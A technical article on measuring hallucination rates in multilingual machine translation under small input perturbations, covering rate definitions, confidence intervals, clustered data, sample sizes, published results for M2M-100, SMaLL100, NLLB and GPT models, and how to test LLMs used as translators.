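Once the labels are final, the results for a language pair fit in a grid with one row per candidate sentence and one column per change. A cell contains 1 if the output was a hallucination and 0 otherwise. The tester still has to choose a denominator, and with three changes per sentence, the rate can differ by a factor of three depending on that choice.

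### Three rates from one grid

Let N be the number of candidates, K the number of altered versions of each, and hᵢₖ the cell for sentence i and change k. Then

rate per output = (sum of all hᵢₖ) / (N × K)

rate per sentence = (sentences with at least one hallucination) / N

rate for change k = (sum of hᵢₖ over all sentences) / N

The rate per output estimates the chance that one small change causes a collapse, which is usually what readers want to know. The rate per sentence is the share of sentences for which at least one of the K changes tried causes a collapse. It is never lower than the rate per output and can be up to K times as high. It rises as the tester tries more changes, so it means little unless the report states K. The 73% from the 2018 Google study was a rate per sentence.

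Raunak and colleagues report the totals for both rates, which can change by quite different amounts. Their memorization experiment found 51 fragile sentences and 431 hallucinations when they measured memorization with chrF, which counts overlapping character sequences. When they used BLEU instead, 42 of the 100 most memorized sentences led to hallucinations, with only 180 in all. The rate per sentence fell by less than a fifth, while the rate per output fell by more than half.

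A separate rate for each type of change is worth reporting even when nobody plans to rank the types. If a tester tries four inserted tokens and one misspelling on each sentence, four-fifths of the outputs come from insertions, so the rate per output mostly reflects them. Averaging the separate rates for insertions and misspellings gives the two types equal weight.

The numerator needs as much care as the denominator because it depends on which detectors are used. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke's Sinhala-English detector flagged 129 (8.7%) of the 1,485 translations from the 1.2-billion-parameter M2M-100 model. Only 36 of those, or 2.4% of the total, also fell below their LaBSE similarity threshold. For each system, they publish how many sentences each combination of three detectors flagged and how many none of them flagged, and these counts add up to 1,485. A reader who trusts only one of the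 detectors can therefore recalculate the rate.

### Summarizing many pairs

For each resource level, Guerreiro and colleagues report the share of language pairs with at least one hallucination, and the mean and median of the pairs' hallucination rates.

The share of pairs is easy to understand but depends heavily on the size of the test. If a pair has a true rate of p and the tester examines n independent outputs, the chance of seeing at least one hallucination is

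1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the true rate were 0.1% in every pair, about 26% of pairs would have at least one hallucination in 300 outputs, 70% in 1,206, and 99% in 5,000. This share is useful for comparing models on the same test, but not for comparing tests of different sizes.

The mean of the pairs' rates uses all the counts, but one pair with a very high rate can account for most of it. A few high rates barely affect the median, and it is often zero when hallucinations are rare, so it hides the pairs a reader should worry about. The mean can also differ from the pooled rate (all hallucinations divided by all outputs) when pairs have different numbers of outputs. If the Welsh pair had 100 outputs and every other pair had 1,000, one Welsh hallucination would count ten times as much in the mean as one French hallucination.

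### Reconstructing the counts behind a published table

The 2023 preprint of the multilingual study gives rates but no counts, and without counts readers cannot judge the uncertainty. The counts can be worked out from the design. The test set had 2,009 sentences, 20% of which is 402. With three changes per sentence, each pair had

402 × 3 = 1,206 outputs

and one hallucination is a rate of 0.083%. The seven low-resource pairs together had 8,442 outputs, the 19 mid-resource pairs 22,914, and the five high-resource pairs 6,030. In the table below, the rates and the numbers of affected pairs come from the preprint, and the counts are a reconstruction.

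| Model | Low: pairs affected | Low: mean rate (median) | Low: reconstructed count | Mid: pairs affected | Mid: mean rate (median) | Mid: reconstructed count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMaLL100 | 2 of 7 | 0.213% (0) | 18 | 2 of 19 | 0.009% (0) | 2 |
| M2M-100, 418 million | 5 of 7 | 0.261% (0.08%) | 22 | 11 of 19 | 0.140% (0.08%) | 32 |
| M2M-100, 1.2 billion | 3 of 7 | 0.083% (0) | 7 | 6 of 19 | 0.035% (0) | 8 |
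| M2M-100, 12 billion | 4 of 7 | 0.296% (0.08%) | 25 | 3 of 19 | 0.017% (0) | 4 |
| ChatGPT | 4 of 7 | 0.059% (0.08%) | 5 | 10 of 19 | 0.183% (0.08%) | 42 |

In the high-resource pairs, the only non-zero rate is SMaLL100's 0.017%, which corresponds to one hallucination.

With 402 candidate sentences, all 11 non-zero mean rates match a whole number of hallucinations to the third decimal place. They don't all match with 401, which would give SMaLL100 a low-resource rate of 0.214%, or with 403, which would give the smallest M2M-100 model 0.260%. One hallucination among 402 sentences would be 0.25%, so the preprint's median of 0.08% is possible only if its rates are per output. The match also shows that the top 20% was 20% of the whole test set, not 20% of the sentences that passed the first threshold.

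The counts and medians together show roughly how the hallucinations were spread across languages. The largest M2M-100 model had 25 hallucinations in four of the seven low-resource languages. The median language had one, so the other three affected languages had the remaining 24. SMaLL100's 18 hallucinations came from two languages.

These counts do not apply to the later journal version, in which Guerreiro and colleagues added speech recognition errors.

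### How much a count of zero or one can tell

Most cells in a test of this size contain zero or one hallucination. A language pair with no hallucinations in 1,206 independent outputs could still have a true rate of up to about 0.25% (one-sided 95% limit, by the 3/n rule).

For one hallucination in 1,206, the exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95% interval runs from roughly 0.002% to 0.46%. The lower end is the rate at which one or more hallucinations would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which one or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. A language pair with one hallucination is therefore practically indistinguishable from a pair with none, although a heatmap may show them in different colours.

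The usual textbook interval fails here. For an observed rate r in n outputs, it is

r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r) / n)

With no hallucinations, the 95% interval from the normal approximation is zero plus or minus zero, which implies perfect certainty. With one, it runs from −0.08% to 0.25%, which includes impossible negative rates. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out both faults in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* and show that the lower limit is negative when the observed rate is below 1 / (1 + n/1.96²). For 1,206 outputs, that means three hallucinations or fewer. The approximation needs a reasonable number of hallucinations as well as outputs, so it can fail on a test of this size even though the paper's title warns only about tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

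Bowyer and colleagues consider the Clopper-Pearson interval wider than necessary and prefer two alternatives. The first, the Wilson interval, runs from about 0.015% to 0.47% for one hallucination in 1,206 outputs. Its upper limit, which matters most for safety, is almost the same as the Clopper-Pearson limit. The second is a Bayesian interval that treats every true rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely beforehand, an assumption that suits exam scores better than rare failures. After 1,206 outputs with no hallucinations, the Bayesian method gives an average estimate of 1/1,208, or 0.083%, about the same as if one had occurred. Bowyer and colleagues ran their main simulations with true rates spread evenly from 0 to 100% and at most 100 items, so their ranking of the methods may not hold for rates near 0.1%. The Clopper-Pearson interval is a cautious default, and standard statistical software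 calculates it in one line of code.

### Three versions of one sentence are not three independent tests

The intervals above treat the 1,206 outputs as independent, but they are not, because each sentence supplies three of them. If a sentence is fragile, perhaps because the model memorized it, a typo and a stray capital may both cause a hallucination.

Raunak and colleagues' counts show how strong this effect can be. If each insertion had independently had the average 14% chance of causing a hallucination, only about one sentence in 100 would have had no hallucinations across all 30 insertions. In fact, 49 had none.

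Statisticians call such a group of related outputs a cluster. If ρ is the correlation between two outputs from the same sentence, the grid carries about as much information as

N × K / (1 + (K − 1) × ρ)

independent outputs. With 402 sentences and three changes, this is 1,206 when ρ is 0, 603 when ρ is 0.5, and 402 when all three versions always succeed or fail together. In that last case, a pair with no hallucinations could have a true rate of up to 0.74% instead of 0.25%.

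Repeating questions across languages also makes an average score less certain. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) analysed MGSM, a school mathematics test that asks the same 250 questions in ten languages. Accounting for this repetition raised the standard error of a model's average score from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error. An average over 31 language pairs that share their source sentences has the same kind of repetition as MGSM.

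Resampling whole sentences takes care of this:

1. Draw source sentences at random from the test set, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original.
2. For each sentence drawn, keep all its altered versions in every language pair where it was a candidate. If a sentence comes up twice, count all its results twice.
3. Recalculate each pair's rate and the averages, using the number of outputs in the new sample as the denominator.
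4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Drawing whole articles is safer in FLORES, where neighbouring sentences come from the same article. If a model chooses its words partly at random, repeated outputs for the same altered sentence also belong in that sentence's cluster. Miller warns against pooling such repeats as if they were new questions.

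Resampling does not work when there are very few hallucinations. If the original sample contains none, every new sample also contains none. If it contains one, about 37% of the new samples leave it out, and the interval runs from 0 to 0.25%, while the exact method gives an upper limit of 0.46%. Bowyer and colleagues also found that resampling gave intervals that were too narrow in small tests.

A simple alternative for individual language pairs is to count the sentences with at least one hallucination and calculate the Clopper-Pearson interval for the rate per sentence. Correlation between versions of the same sentence then does not invalidate the interval. The upper limit also applies to the rate per output, because the rate per output cannot be higher than the rate per sentence.

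Bowyer and colleagues offer a more elaborate model that gives each cluster its own failure probability and estimates how much these probabilities vary. In their simulations, it was the only method tested that gave intervals of the right width for clustered data at every sample size. For hallucinations, the tester should replace the model's uniform prior with one that favours low rates, and report the change.

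### How many outputs a comparison needs

Suppose one system hallucinates on 0.1% of altered sentences and another on 0.3%. A common formula for the number of independent outputs needed from each system is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With p₁ = 0.001 and p₂ = 0.003, n is about 7,800. At that size, a tester would expect about 8 hallucinations from one system and 23 from the other. Exact tests suit such small counts better but need a somewhat larger n.

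This is far more than the multilingual study had for one language pair. With 1,206 independent outputs per system, a tester could reliably distinguish a rate of 0.1% only from rates of about 0.9% or higher. The seven low-resource pairs together had 8,442 outputs per model, which would be just enough if the outputs were independent. Miller's advice that a new test should have at least 1,000 questions comes from an example with a difference of three percentage points, 15 times the 0.2-point difference here.

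Testing more sentences adds more information than making more changes to the same ones. If ρ is 0.2, 402 sentences provide at most as much information as 402 / 0.2 = 2,010 independent outputs, however many tokens the tester inserts. The tester could include every sentence that passes the first threshold, though even all 2,009 FLORES sentences with three changes each would fall short of 7,800 outputs.

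Comparing the systems on the same altered sentences can reduce the number needed, because some sentences are hard for both. Miller recommends such paired comparisons wherever possible. When failures are rare, the reduction depends on how often the systems fail on the same sentences. About 3,900 outputs are enough if the worse system hallucinates on every sentence where the better one does, but pairing does not reduce the number needed if the two never hallucinate on the same sentence.

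McNemar's test is the standard test for paired results of this kind. It counts only the outputs on which exactly one of the two systems hallucinated. If the systems were equally reliable, each of these hallucinations would be equally likely to come from either system. If all of them come from one system, five give a p-value of 0.063 and six give 0.031, so no result with fewer than six such outputs can be significant at the 5% level. Because McNemar's test also assumes independence, testers should apply it to sentences rather than to individual outputs.

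### When there are 31 pairs to compare

A table with 31 rows will contain some large differences by chance. Suppose the true rate were 0.1% in every pair and the outputs were independent. With 1,206 outputs per pair, about nine pairs would show no hallucinations, and there would be a 66% chance that at least one pair had four or more, a rate of 0.33% or higher. A reader might easily mistake that higher rate for a problem specific to the language.

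If two equally reliable systems are compared separately in 31 language pairs, with a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 80%. Holm's correction limits that chance to 5%. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/31, the next with 0.05/30 and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold. To pass the first step with McNemar's test, one system must hallucinate on at least 11 inputs where the other does not, even if the reverse never happens. The less strict Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences declared significant, which is reasonable when the aim is to choose languages for a larger follow-up test.

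The Python library *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) includes these tests, both corrections and resampling by cluster. Chandrahas reconstructed counts from the published scores of nine language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions, and compared all 36 pairs of models. Three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking were not significant after Holm's correction. The correction has to cover every comparison the tester made, including unreported ones.

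Averages over a resource level avoid most of these comparisons, but they can depend on one or two languages. SMaLL100's 18 low-resource hallucinations came from two languages, so at least nine came from one of them. Without that language, the mean would fall from 0.213% to 0.124% or less. Testers should recalculate each average leaving out one language at a time, and report any ranking that changes.

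Resampling sentences is enough for a claim about the seven languages tested, but for a claim about low-resource languages in general, the sample size is effectively seven, however many sentences there are. A permutation test, for example, calculates the difference between two systems in each language, then checks how often randomly reversing the signs of those differences would give an average difference at least as large. Seven languages allow only 128 combinations of signs, so even if one system is worse in all seven, the two-sided p-value cannot be lower than 1.6%.

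### A results table that others can check

The table below uses invented numbers to show a suitable format for one system. Each pair has 402 candidates and three changes per sentence, and English is the source language. The intervals are two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson intervals for the rate per sentence.

| Target | Sentences that passed the first threshold | Outputs tested | Flagged | Confirmed by readers | Rate per output | Sentences affected | Rate per sentence (interval) | Token / misspelling / capitals |
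|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welsh | 640 | 1,206 | 11 | 9 | 0.75% | 5 | 1.2% (0.4–2.9%) | 5 / 3 / 1 |
| Swahili | 1,480 | 1,206 | 3 | 2 | 0.17% | 2 | 0.5% (0.06–1.8%) | 1 / 1 / 0 |
| Czech | 1,790 | 1,206 | 1 | 1 | 0.08% | 1 | 0.2% (0.006–1.4%) | 1 / 0 / 0 |
| French | 1,930 | 1,206 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% (0–0.9%) | 0 / 0 / 0 |

The second column shows how selective the test was. Candidates make up most of the sentences that the systems could translate for Welsh, but only about a fifth for French. If annotators also read a sample of unflagged outputs, the table needs another column for the estimated total. The interval for that estimate must include the uncertainty from reading only a sample, which the exact method does not cover.

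The following facts should accompany the table, in addition to the details of the test set and systems:

- The detection rule, both thresholds, and the other systems that helped determine the candidates
- The number of altered versions of each sentence for each kind of change, and how many of them turned out identical to the original
- The number of outputs missing because of server errors or refused requests, and whether they count in the denominator
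- The method behind each interval, and whether the tester resampled outputs, sentences or articles
- The mean, median and share of affected pairs at each resource level, with the mean recalculated without the worst language
- For each comparison between systems, the number of sentences on which only one of them hallucinated
- The number of comparisons made and the correction used
- A file with one row per output, giving the sentence, article, language pair, change, system, both scores and final label

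## What the tests found for multilingual translation models

Guerreiro and colleagues posted their multilingual study as a preprint in March 2023 and published a revised version in a journal that December. The figures below come from the preprint unless stated otherwise. The journal version adds speech recognition errors and has the same conclusions about the four encoder-decoder models.

Altering the input sentences rarely caused hallucinations. Even in low-resource languages, the worst of the four models hallucinated on about 1 in 340 altered sentences. On unaltered text, the same model hallucinated in 11% of translations to and from low-resource languages. This rate is much higher mainly because the perturbation test used only sentences that the models already translated well.

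| Model | Altered text: low | Altered text: mid | Altered text: high | Unaltered text: low (median) | Unaltered text: mid | Unaltered text: high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMaLL100 | 0.213% | 0.009% | 0.017% | 2.352% (0.57%) | 0.055% | 0.005% |
| M2M-100, 418 million parameters | 0.261% | 0.140% | 0% | 15.20% (2.86%) | 0.254% | 0.025% |
| M2M-100, 1.2 billion | 0.083% | 0.035% | 0% | 12.53% (1.42%) | 0.110% | 0.010% |
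| M2M-100, 12 billion | 0.296% | 0.017% | 0% | 11.22% (2.19%) | 0.034% | 0% |

Each rate is the mean across the language pairs at that resource level. The altered sentences were all in English, while the unaltered text covered translation from English into 32 other languages and from those languages into English.

### Resource level

Under perturbation, SMaLL100 produced one hallucination in high-resource languages, and the M2M-100 models produced none. Every model hallucinated more in low-resource languages than in mid-resource ones, from about twice as much for the smallest M2M-100 model to more than twenty times as much for SMaLL100.

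Guerreiro and colleagues expected this pattern, because a model trained on more translated text in a language should be less affected by a damaged source. But the low-resource translations were probably also weaker to begin with, which may explain part of the gap.

Results also differed among languages at the same resource level. SMaLL100 hallucinated in only two of the seven low-resource languages, while the smallest M2M-100 model did so in five. The target language can matter as much as the source sentence. In *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, 2,178 English sentences caused a language model to hallucinate when translating into Chinese, but only 5 to 19 of them did so for each of the other target languages.

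### Larger models were not always safer

In mid-resource languages, the reconstructed number of hallucinations fell from 32 for the smallest M2M-100 model to 8 for the medium one and 4 for the largest. In low-resource languages, it fell from 22 to 7, then rose to 25.

The largest model and SMaLL100 both hallucinated considerably more often in Asturian, a Romance language of northern Spain, than the smallest M2M-100 model did, which partly explains the ranking for low-resource languages. Almost all of the largest model's low-resource hallucinations came from three languages, so leaving out one could change its position in the ranking. There were so few hallucinations that the low-resource results are weak evidence about the effect of model size.

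The largest model's ordinary Asturian translations were not especially good either. Model size made little difference in Asturian, where the three M2M-100 models had COMET scores of 67.8, 69.8 and 67.6, from smallest to largest. In Welsh, another low-resource language, the scores rose with size from 34.1 to 56.2 to 71.2.

All three M2M-100 models learned from the same sentence pairs, so Guerreiro and colleagues took the Asturian result as a sign that hallucinations can arise in ways unrelated to the training data. This conclusion is too strong, because models of different sizes can learn different things from the same data. SMaLL100 may have inherited its weakness in Asturian from the largest model, which it was trained to imitate. On unaltered text, it reproduced some of that model's toxic hallucinations exactly.

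### The small distilled model

SMaLL100 has the fewest parameters of the four models, yet it hallucinated less than its teacher in low- and mid-resource languages. On altered text, it produced 18 hallucinations to its teacher's 25 in low-resource languages and 2 to its teacher's 4 in mid-resource ones, but chance could easily explain these differences. The journal version provides stronger evidence. Guerreiro and colleagues repeated the perturbation test on WMT 2022 data, and SMaLL100 again had consistently lower hallucination rates than the M2M-100 models.

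On unaltered text in low-resource languages, SMaLL100 hallucinated in 2.352% of 32,144 translations (about 760), while its teacher hallucinated in 11.22% (about 3,600). That difference is too large to be due to chance. In mid-resource languages, however, SMaLL100 hallucinated slightly more often than its teacher.

A low hallucination rate is a poor guide to how well SMaLL100 translates. In Welsh, its COMET score was 46.4, far below its teacher's 71.2. Across low-resource directions, the correlation between COMET scores and natural hallucination rates was −0.80 to −0.85 for the M2M-100 models, but only −0.39 for SMaLL100.

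### Did good translations collapse as easily as weak ones?

Guerreiro and colleagues concluded that hallucinations under perturbation do not depend on the quality of the original translation. In the preprint, the correlations between the two were only −0.02 to −0.05.

Correlations this weak can still hide a large gap in quality, and the reconstructed counts make it possible to estimate its size. The smallest M2M-100 model produced 54 hallucinations in 37,386 outputs, so p is 0.00144, and its correlation was −0.05. Rearranging the earlier formula gives

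d = r / √(p(1 − p)) = −0.05 / 0.038 = −1.3

The original translations of the sentences that collapsed scored about 1.3 standard deviations lower, on average, than the others. The same calculation gives a gap of 1.3 for SMaLL100, 1.5 for the medium M2M-100 model and 0.7 for the largest. These are rough estimates because the published correlations have only two decimal places.

The calculation also assumes that the researchers pooled the outputs from all 31 language pairs. If they did, part of the gap comes from differences between languages, because low-resource languages have both lower scores and more hallucinations. Even so, the results suggest that good translations were less fragile than weak ones.

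### Why the rates on unaltered text were higher

The two sets of rates measure different things, so dividing one by the other is not useful. This difference also makes it less surprising that a test designed to provoke hallucinations found so few.

The two tests differ most importantly in which sentences they used. The natural test used the whole test set, including sentences that a model could never translate. The perturbation test used only sentences that had been translated well, so it counted only new failures.

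The natural test also included harder languages, adding Azerbaijani, Pashto and Tamil and leaving out Afrikaans and Tagalog. A few directions raised the averages considerably. The smallest M2M-100 model had a mean hallucination rate of 15.20% over 16 low-resource directions but a median of 2.86%, so the worst eight directions must have averaged at least 27%.

The tests also used different detectors. The two-part rule misses unrelated outputs that score above 3 spBLEU. The natural test could still catch them because it used the repeated-phrase count and ALTI+, which flags an output when the source contributes very little to it.

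Guerreiro and colleagues set the ALTI+ threshold separately for each model, at the lowest 0.02% of its scores on high-resource WMT translations. A natural hallucination rate of around 0.02% or less in high-resource languages is therefore partly a result of this threshold, and does not independently measure how rare hallucinations are in French or German. The comparison between languages is still good evidence that hallucination rates are much worse in other languages.

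Some failures on unaltered text were severe. One M2M-100 model translated a Welsh sentence about tourists visiting landmarks as a statement about sets of prime numbers. Detached hallucinations like this were more common in low-resource languages, while most hallucinations in mid- and high-resource languages were oscillatory. More than one in eight hallucinations in Tamil contained toxic text, and different models often produced the same toxic text for several unrelated source sentences.

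To measure how much typos increase hallucination, a tester could run the detectors for natural hallucinations on the whole test set with and without typos. The measured increase would then include sentences of every quality.

### Into and out of English

For unaltered text, the preprint and the journal version give the same rates in each direction, averaged over all 32 languages:

| Model | Out of English | Into English |
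|---|---|---|
| SMaLL100 | 1.022% | 0.221% |
| M2M-100, 418 million parameters | 6.152% | 1.756% |
| M2M-100, 1.2 billion | 4.110% | 2.290% |
| M2M-100, 12 billion | 3.169% | 2.483% |

Every model hallucinated more when translating out of English than into it. The gap narrowed as the M2M-100 models grew, because larger models hallucinated less out of English and more into it. Guerreiro and colleagues' conclusion that scaling up consistently reduces hallucinations holds for the averages at each resource level, but not for translation into English.

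Almost all of these hallucinations came from the eight low-resource languages, so we can estimate the rates for those languages alone. For translation out of English, the rate fell from about 24% for the smallest model to 16% for the medium one and 13% for the largest. For translation into English, it rose from 6 or 7% to 9% and then 10%.

The increase is surprising because the largest model had a higher COMET score than the smallest when translating each of these eight languages into English. One or two languages may account for the increase, or the separate ALTI+ thresholds may make the models hard to compare. Either way, a tester who needs translation into English should not assume the largest model is the safest.

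Translation direction also affected the type of hallucination. More than 90% of off-target hallucinations occurred in translations out of English. Nearly all hallucinations in translations from mid- and high-resource languages into English were oscillatory.

### Pairs without English

Guerreiro and colleagues also tested 25 language pairs without English, such as Greek to Turkish, on unaltered text. In the ten low-resource pairs, the average hallucination rate was 12.61% for the smallest M2M-100 model, 12.22% for the medium one, 6.580% for the largest and 2.160% for SMaLL100. The medium model hallucinated in nearly half of its translations from Romanian to Armenian and from Afrikaans to Zulu, and these two pairs account for most of its average.

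*Mitigating Hallucinations and Off-target Machine Translation with Source-Contrastive and Language-Contrastive Decoding* (Sennrich, Vamvas and Mohammadshahi, 2023) tested two of the same models on all 25 pairs, which helps show how much a result depends on the detector. It counted outputs with a chrF2 score below 10, which share very few short character sequences with the reference, and separately counted outputs with repeated phrases. The first row below is calculated from the averages in the 2023 preprint.

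| What counts as a hallucination | M2M-100, 418 million | SMaLL100 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low source contribution or repeated phrases | 5.3% | 0.9% | 5.9 |
| chrF2 below 10 | 2.1% | 1.3% | 1.6 |
| Repeated phrases only | 2.4% | 0.7% | 3.4 |

SMaLL100 did better on all three measures, by factors ranging from less than two to almost six. The comparison is not exact, because Sennrich and colleagues used only the devtest half of FLORES and kept five partial translations during beam search instead of four. These small differences are unlikely to explain most of the variation.

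The tests also covered 29 harder directions among Afrikaans, Asturian, Croatian, Pashto, Urdu and Zulu, where 13.0% of the M2M-100 model's outputs and 10.6% of SMaLL100's scored below 10. But SMaLL100's overall chrF2 score was lower than the M2M-100 model's in some of these directions, such as Urdu to Zulu (11.6 against 16.0). In four directions between English and German or French, the share of outputs below 10 was 0.0% for both models.

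Some low-scoring outputs were in the wrong language. The M2M-100 model produced English in 9.1% of its translations from Afrikaans to Zulu.

### Medical text

Earlier studies had found that small models trained on one kind of text hallucinated more on another. Guerreiro and colleagues tested this on unaltered COVID-19 material from TICO-19, including scientific papers and news articles, in 18 translation directions to and from English.

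In low-resource directions, every model hallucinated slightly less on the medical text than on FLORES. In the preprint, the smallest M2M-100 model's rates were 6.262% on the medical text and 7.778% on FLORES, and the largest model's were 0.596% and 1.008%. In mid-resource directions, three of the four models hallucinated slightly more on the medical text. The medium M2M-100 model had the largest increase, 0.095 percentage points according to the journal version.

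The researchers suggest that M2M-100's training data covers so many subjects that medical text is not new to the model. But the low-resource result rests on only two languages, Pashto and Swahili, and much of the material is edited prose, so it provides little evidence of how the models would handle a hurried conversation between a doctor and a patient. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026), which examined translations by large language models, found that hallucinations were prevalent in Dinka and Kanuri, and singled out conversational medical text.

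### Newer translation models

M2M-100 dates from 2020 and SMaLL100 from 2022, so their hallucination rates are not reliable estimates for current systems. In *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, Peters and Martins (2024) found that recent multilingual models and large language models were far more robust to many kinds of noise than earlier models, even when they performed similarly on clean text. However, this robustness does not guarantee a low hallucination rate, which depends on rare, extreme failures.

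There is also some direct evidence that Meta's NLLB models improve on M2M-100. Guerreiro and colleagues took unaltered sentences on which an M2M-100 model or SMaLL100 had hallucinated and had other models translate them. Models from the same family often failed on the same sentences, particularly when the original hallucination was detached. A 3.3-billion-parameter NLLB model produced much better translations, especially in low-resource languages, with almost no oscillation. NLLB can therefore often do better where M2M-100 fails, but the test did not measure how often NLLB hallucinates on sentences that M2M-100 translates well.

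Obeysekara and Jayatilleke's unverified 2026 counts for Sinhala to English also favour NLLB over M2M-100.

Supryadi, Pan and Xiong (2024), in *An Empirical Study on the Robustness of Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, tested NLLB on real noisy text. They collected 1,001 Indonesian comments from Twitter, had people translate them into Chinese, and hand-labelled the errors in the output of four NLLB models. The table shows how many hallucinations occurred on comments with each of three kinds of noise, out of the ten they recorded. A comment can appear in more than one column.

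| NLLB model | Grammatical errors | Slang | Spelling errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled, 600 million parameters | 63 | 81 | 13 |
| Distilled, 1.3 billion | 82 | 85 | 14 |
| Not distilled, 1.3 billion | 64 | 85 | 12 |
| Not distilled, 3.3 billion | 60 | 67 | 5 |

The largest model did best in all three columns, but the smaller models did not improve steadily with size. Of the 647 comments with grammatical errors, the models hallucinated on between 9% and 13%. These are not perturbation rates, because Supryadi and colleagues did not translate corrected versions of the comments, so we cannot tell whether the noise caused the hallucinations. Overall translation quality was poor, with BLEU scores of 11 to 14.

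Comparing the two 1.3-billion-parameter models is a useful check on the SMaLL100 result. The distilled model hallucinated as often as the non-distilled one on comments with slang, and more often on comments with grammatical errors. If distillation itself prevented hallucinations, we would expect the distilled model to hallucinate less often on both.

Results from 2025 suggest that the teacher model and the training method both affect hallucination. *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages* trained small models on several of the teacher's translations of each sentence instead of one. The small models hallucinated less in most language pairs, but from English to Bambara, where the teacher was particularly poor, training on ten translations per sentence led to more hallucinations than training on one.

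## Testing large language models used as translators

The perturbation test used on encoder-decoder translation models can also be used on large language models, but a large language model may respond without attempting a translation. For example, ChatGPT replied in Vietnamese that it would not translate the Luxembourg sentence with a stray "it" in front. A language identifier would not flag this reply, since it is in the right language. Under the two-part rule, the reply counts as a hallucination because it shares almost no wording with the reference.

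Language models also often choose words partly at random, so a translation of the same sentence can fail once and succeed on the next attempt. A tester who ignores this may blame a typo for a failure that would have happened anyway.

### Refusals, comments and wrong languages

Vasileva and Sim found that models refused to translate vulgar or threatening language and text they treated as copyrighted. One model declined to translate a complaint, with swearing, about a file that would not open in OneDrive, and offered to translate a politer version. Another model, given "1/3" to translate into Japanese, produced a comment that a fraction needs no translation, followed by a Japanese version. Some outputs were correct translations preceded by a phrase such as "Translation into Italian:".

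A model that refuses because of swearing will usually refuse the original sentence too, which keeps that sentence out of the candidates. The refusals that a perturbation test records are more like the Vietnamese one, where nothing in the source was offensive. Added comments rarely count as hallucinations, because a perfect 20-word translation followed by 60 words of unrelated explanation would still score about 24 BLEU, far above the threshold of 3. Testers who care about comments need to count them separately.

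Sometimes a model seems to translate the prompt instead of the source. Guerreiro and colleagues gave ChatGPT a misspelled sentence about a plane diverted to Afghanistan. The Czech output was an instruction to translate the sentence into Czech, with the English text inside it, and ended with the Czech word for "Target:", probably because the prompt ended with a similar label.

The taxonomy in *Challenging Multilingual LLMs* has four labels: untranslated content, incorrect language, extraneous addition and repetition. In one example of incorrect language, a model asked to translate a line about small arms into Japanese translated it into Chinese. None of the four clearly fits a blank output or a refusal written in the target language, so a perturbation test needs separate labels for these.

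Researchers also can't see the internal calculations of commercial models. Guerreiro and colleagues left the GPT models out of their test for natural hallucinations because ALTI+, their main detector, requires those calculations. They therefore have no GPT hallucination rates on unaltered text to compare with the rates under perturbation.

### How random sampling affects the test

Most language models have a temperature setting that controls how random the choice of words is. If the model gives token i the probability pᵢ, then at temperature T the chance of choosing it is

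pᵢ^(1/T) / (sum of pⱼ^(1/T) over all tokens j)

A hallucination rate describes a model at a particular temperature setting. At a temperature of 1, the model's token probabilities are unchanged. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of choosing the most probable token approaches 1. Suppose the first word of a refusal has a probability of 0.5% and the first word of a good translation has the other 99.5%. On average, the model would refuse once in 200 attempts at a temperature of 1, once in about 40,000 at 0.5, and never at 0.

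Random sampling also weakens the two-part rule. Suppose a model hallucinates in 0.2% of its outputs whether or not the source contains a typo. With 400 candidates and three changes to each, a tester would expect 2.4 hallucinations and, under the rule, would attribute all of them to the changes.

A control solves this problem. After choosing the candidates, the tester translates each unaltered source again and scores the new output in the same way:

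effect of the change = failure rate on altered sources − failure rate on the repeated, unaltered sources

The control needs new translations of the unaltered sources, because the tester kept only sentences whose first translation was good. Guerreiro and colleagues do not report such a control for the GPT models. Their encoder-decoder models did not need one, because beam search gives the same output each time.

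They found that almost all the GPT models' hallucinations disappeared when they sampled again, and suggested that many were just "bad luck". This is what we would expect if every altered sentence had a small chance of failing. With a 0.1% chance each time, 99.9% of failures would disappear on the second attempt. If typos had made a few sentences fail every time, sampling again would not have helped. The failures should still count toward the hallucination rate, since most users see only the first output.

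### Fixing the prompt and repeating the outputs

Studies of language models differ in their prompts and settings. *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (Bansal, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) compared commercial systems on COVID-19 text, while Peters and Martins studied typing errors.

| Study | Prompt | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Guerreiro and colleagues | A template from an earlier study of GPT models, with no example translations | Default settings, partly random |
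| Peters and Martins | Names both languages and labels the source and target | Temperature 0 for GPT-3.5, beam search for the other models |
| *Challenging Multilingual LLMs* | Calls the model a multilingual expert and asks for only the translation | Temperature 0, at most 1,024 new tokens |
| Bansal and colleagues | Asks for one line without transliterations or explanations | Temperature 0 for three models, reasoning turned off for two others |

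Only the last two prompts tell the model to leave out explanations, so a difference in how often models comment could come from the prompt alone.

Newer models can also write out reasoning before they answer. Bansal and colleagues turned reasoning off for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini. With it on, GPT-5.4-mini was very slow when translating into low-resource languages, used many tokens and returned blank outputs. Counting those blanks as hallucinations would mostly measure a problem with the settings.

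A workable procedure is:

1. Write one prompt that names both languages, marks where the source begins and ends, and asks for only the translation. Try it out on sentences outside the test set, then leave it unchanged.
2. Record the exact model version, dates, temperature, output limit and reasoning setting.
3. Start a new conversation for every sentence, and send the original and altered versions in random order over the same period.
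4. Choose the candidates from one output per original sentence. Then collect new outputs for both the originals and the altered versions.
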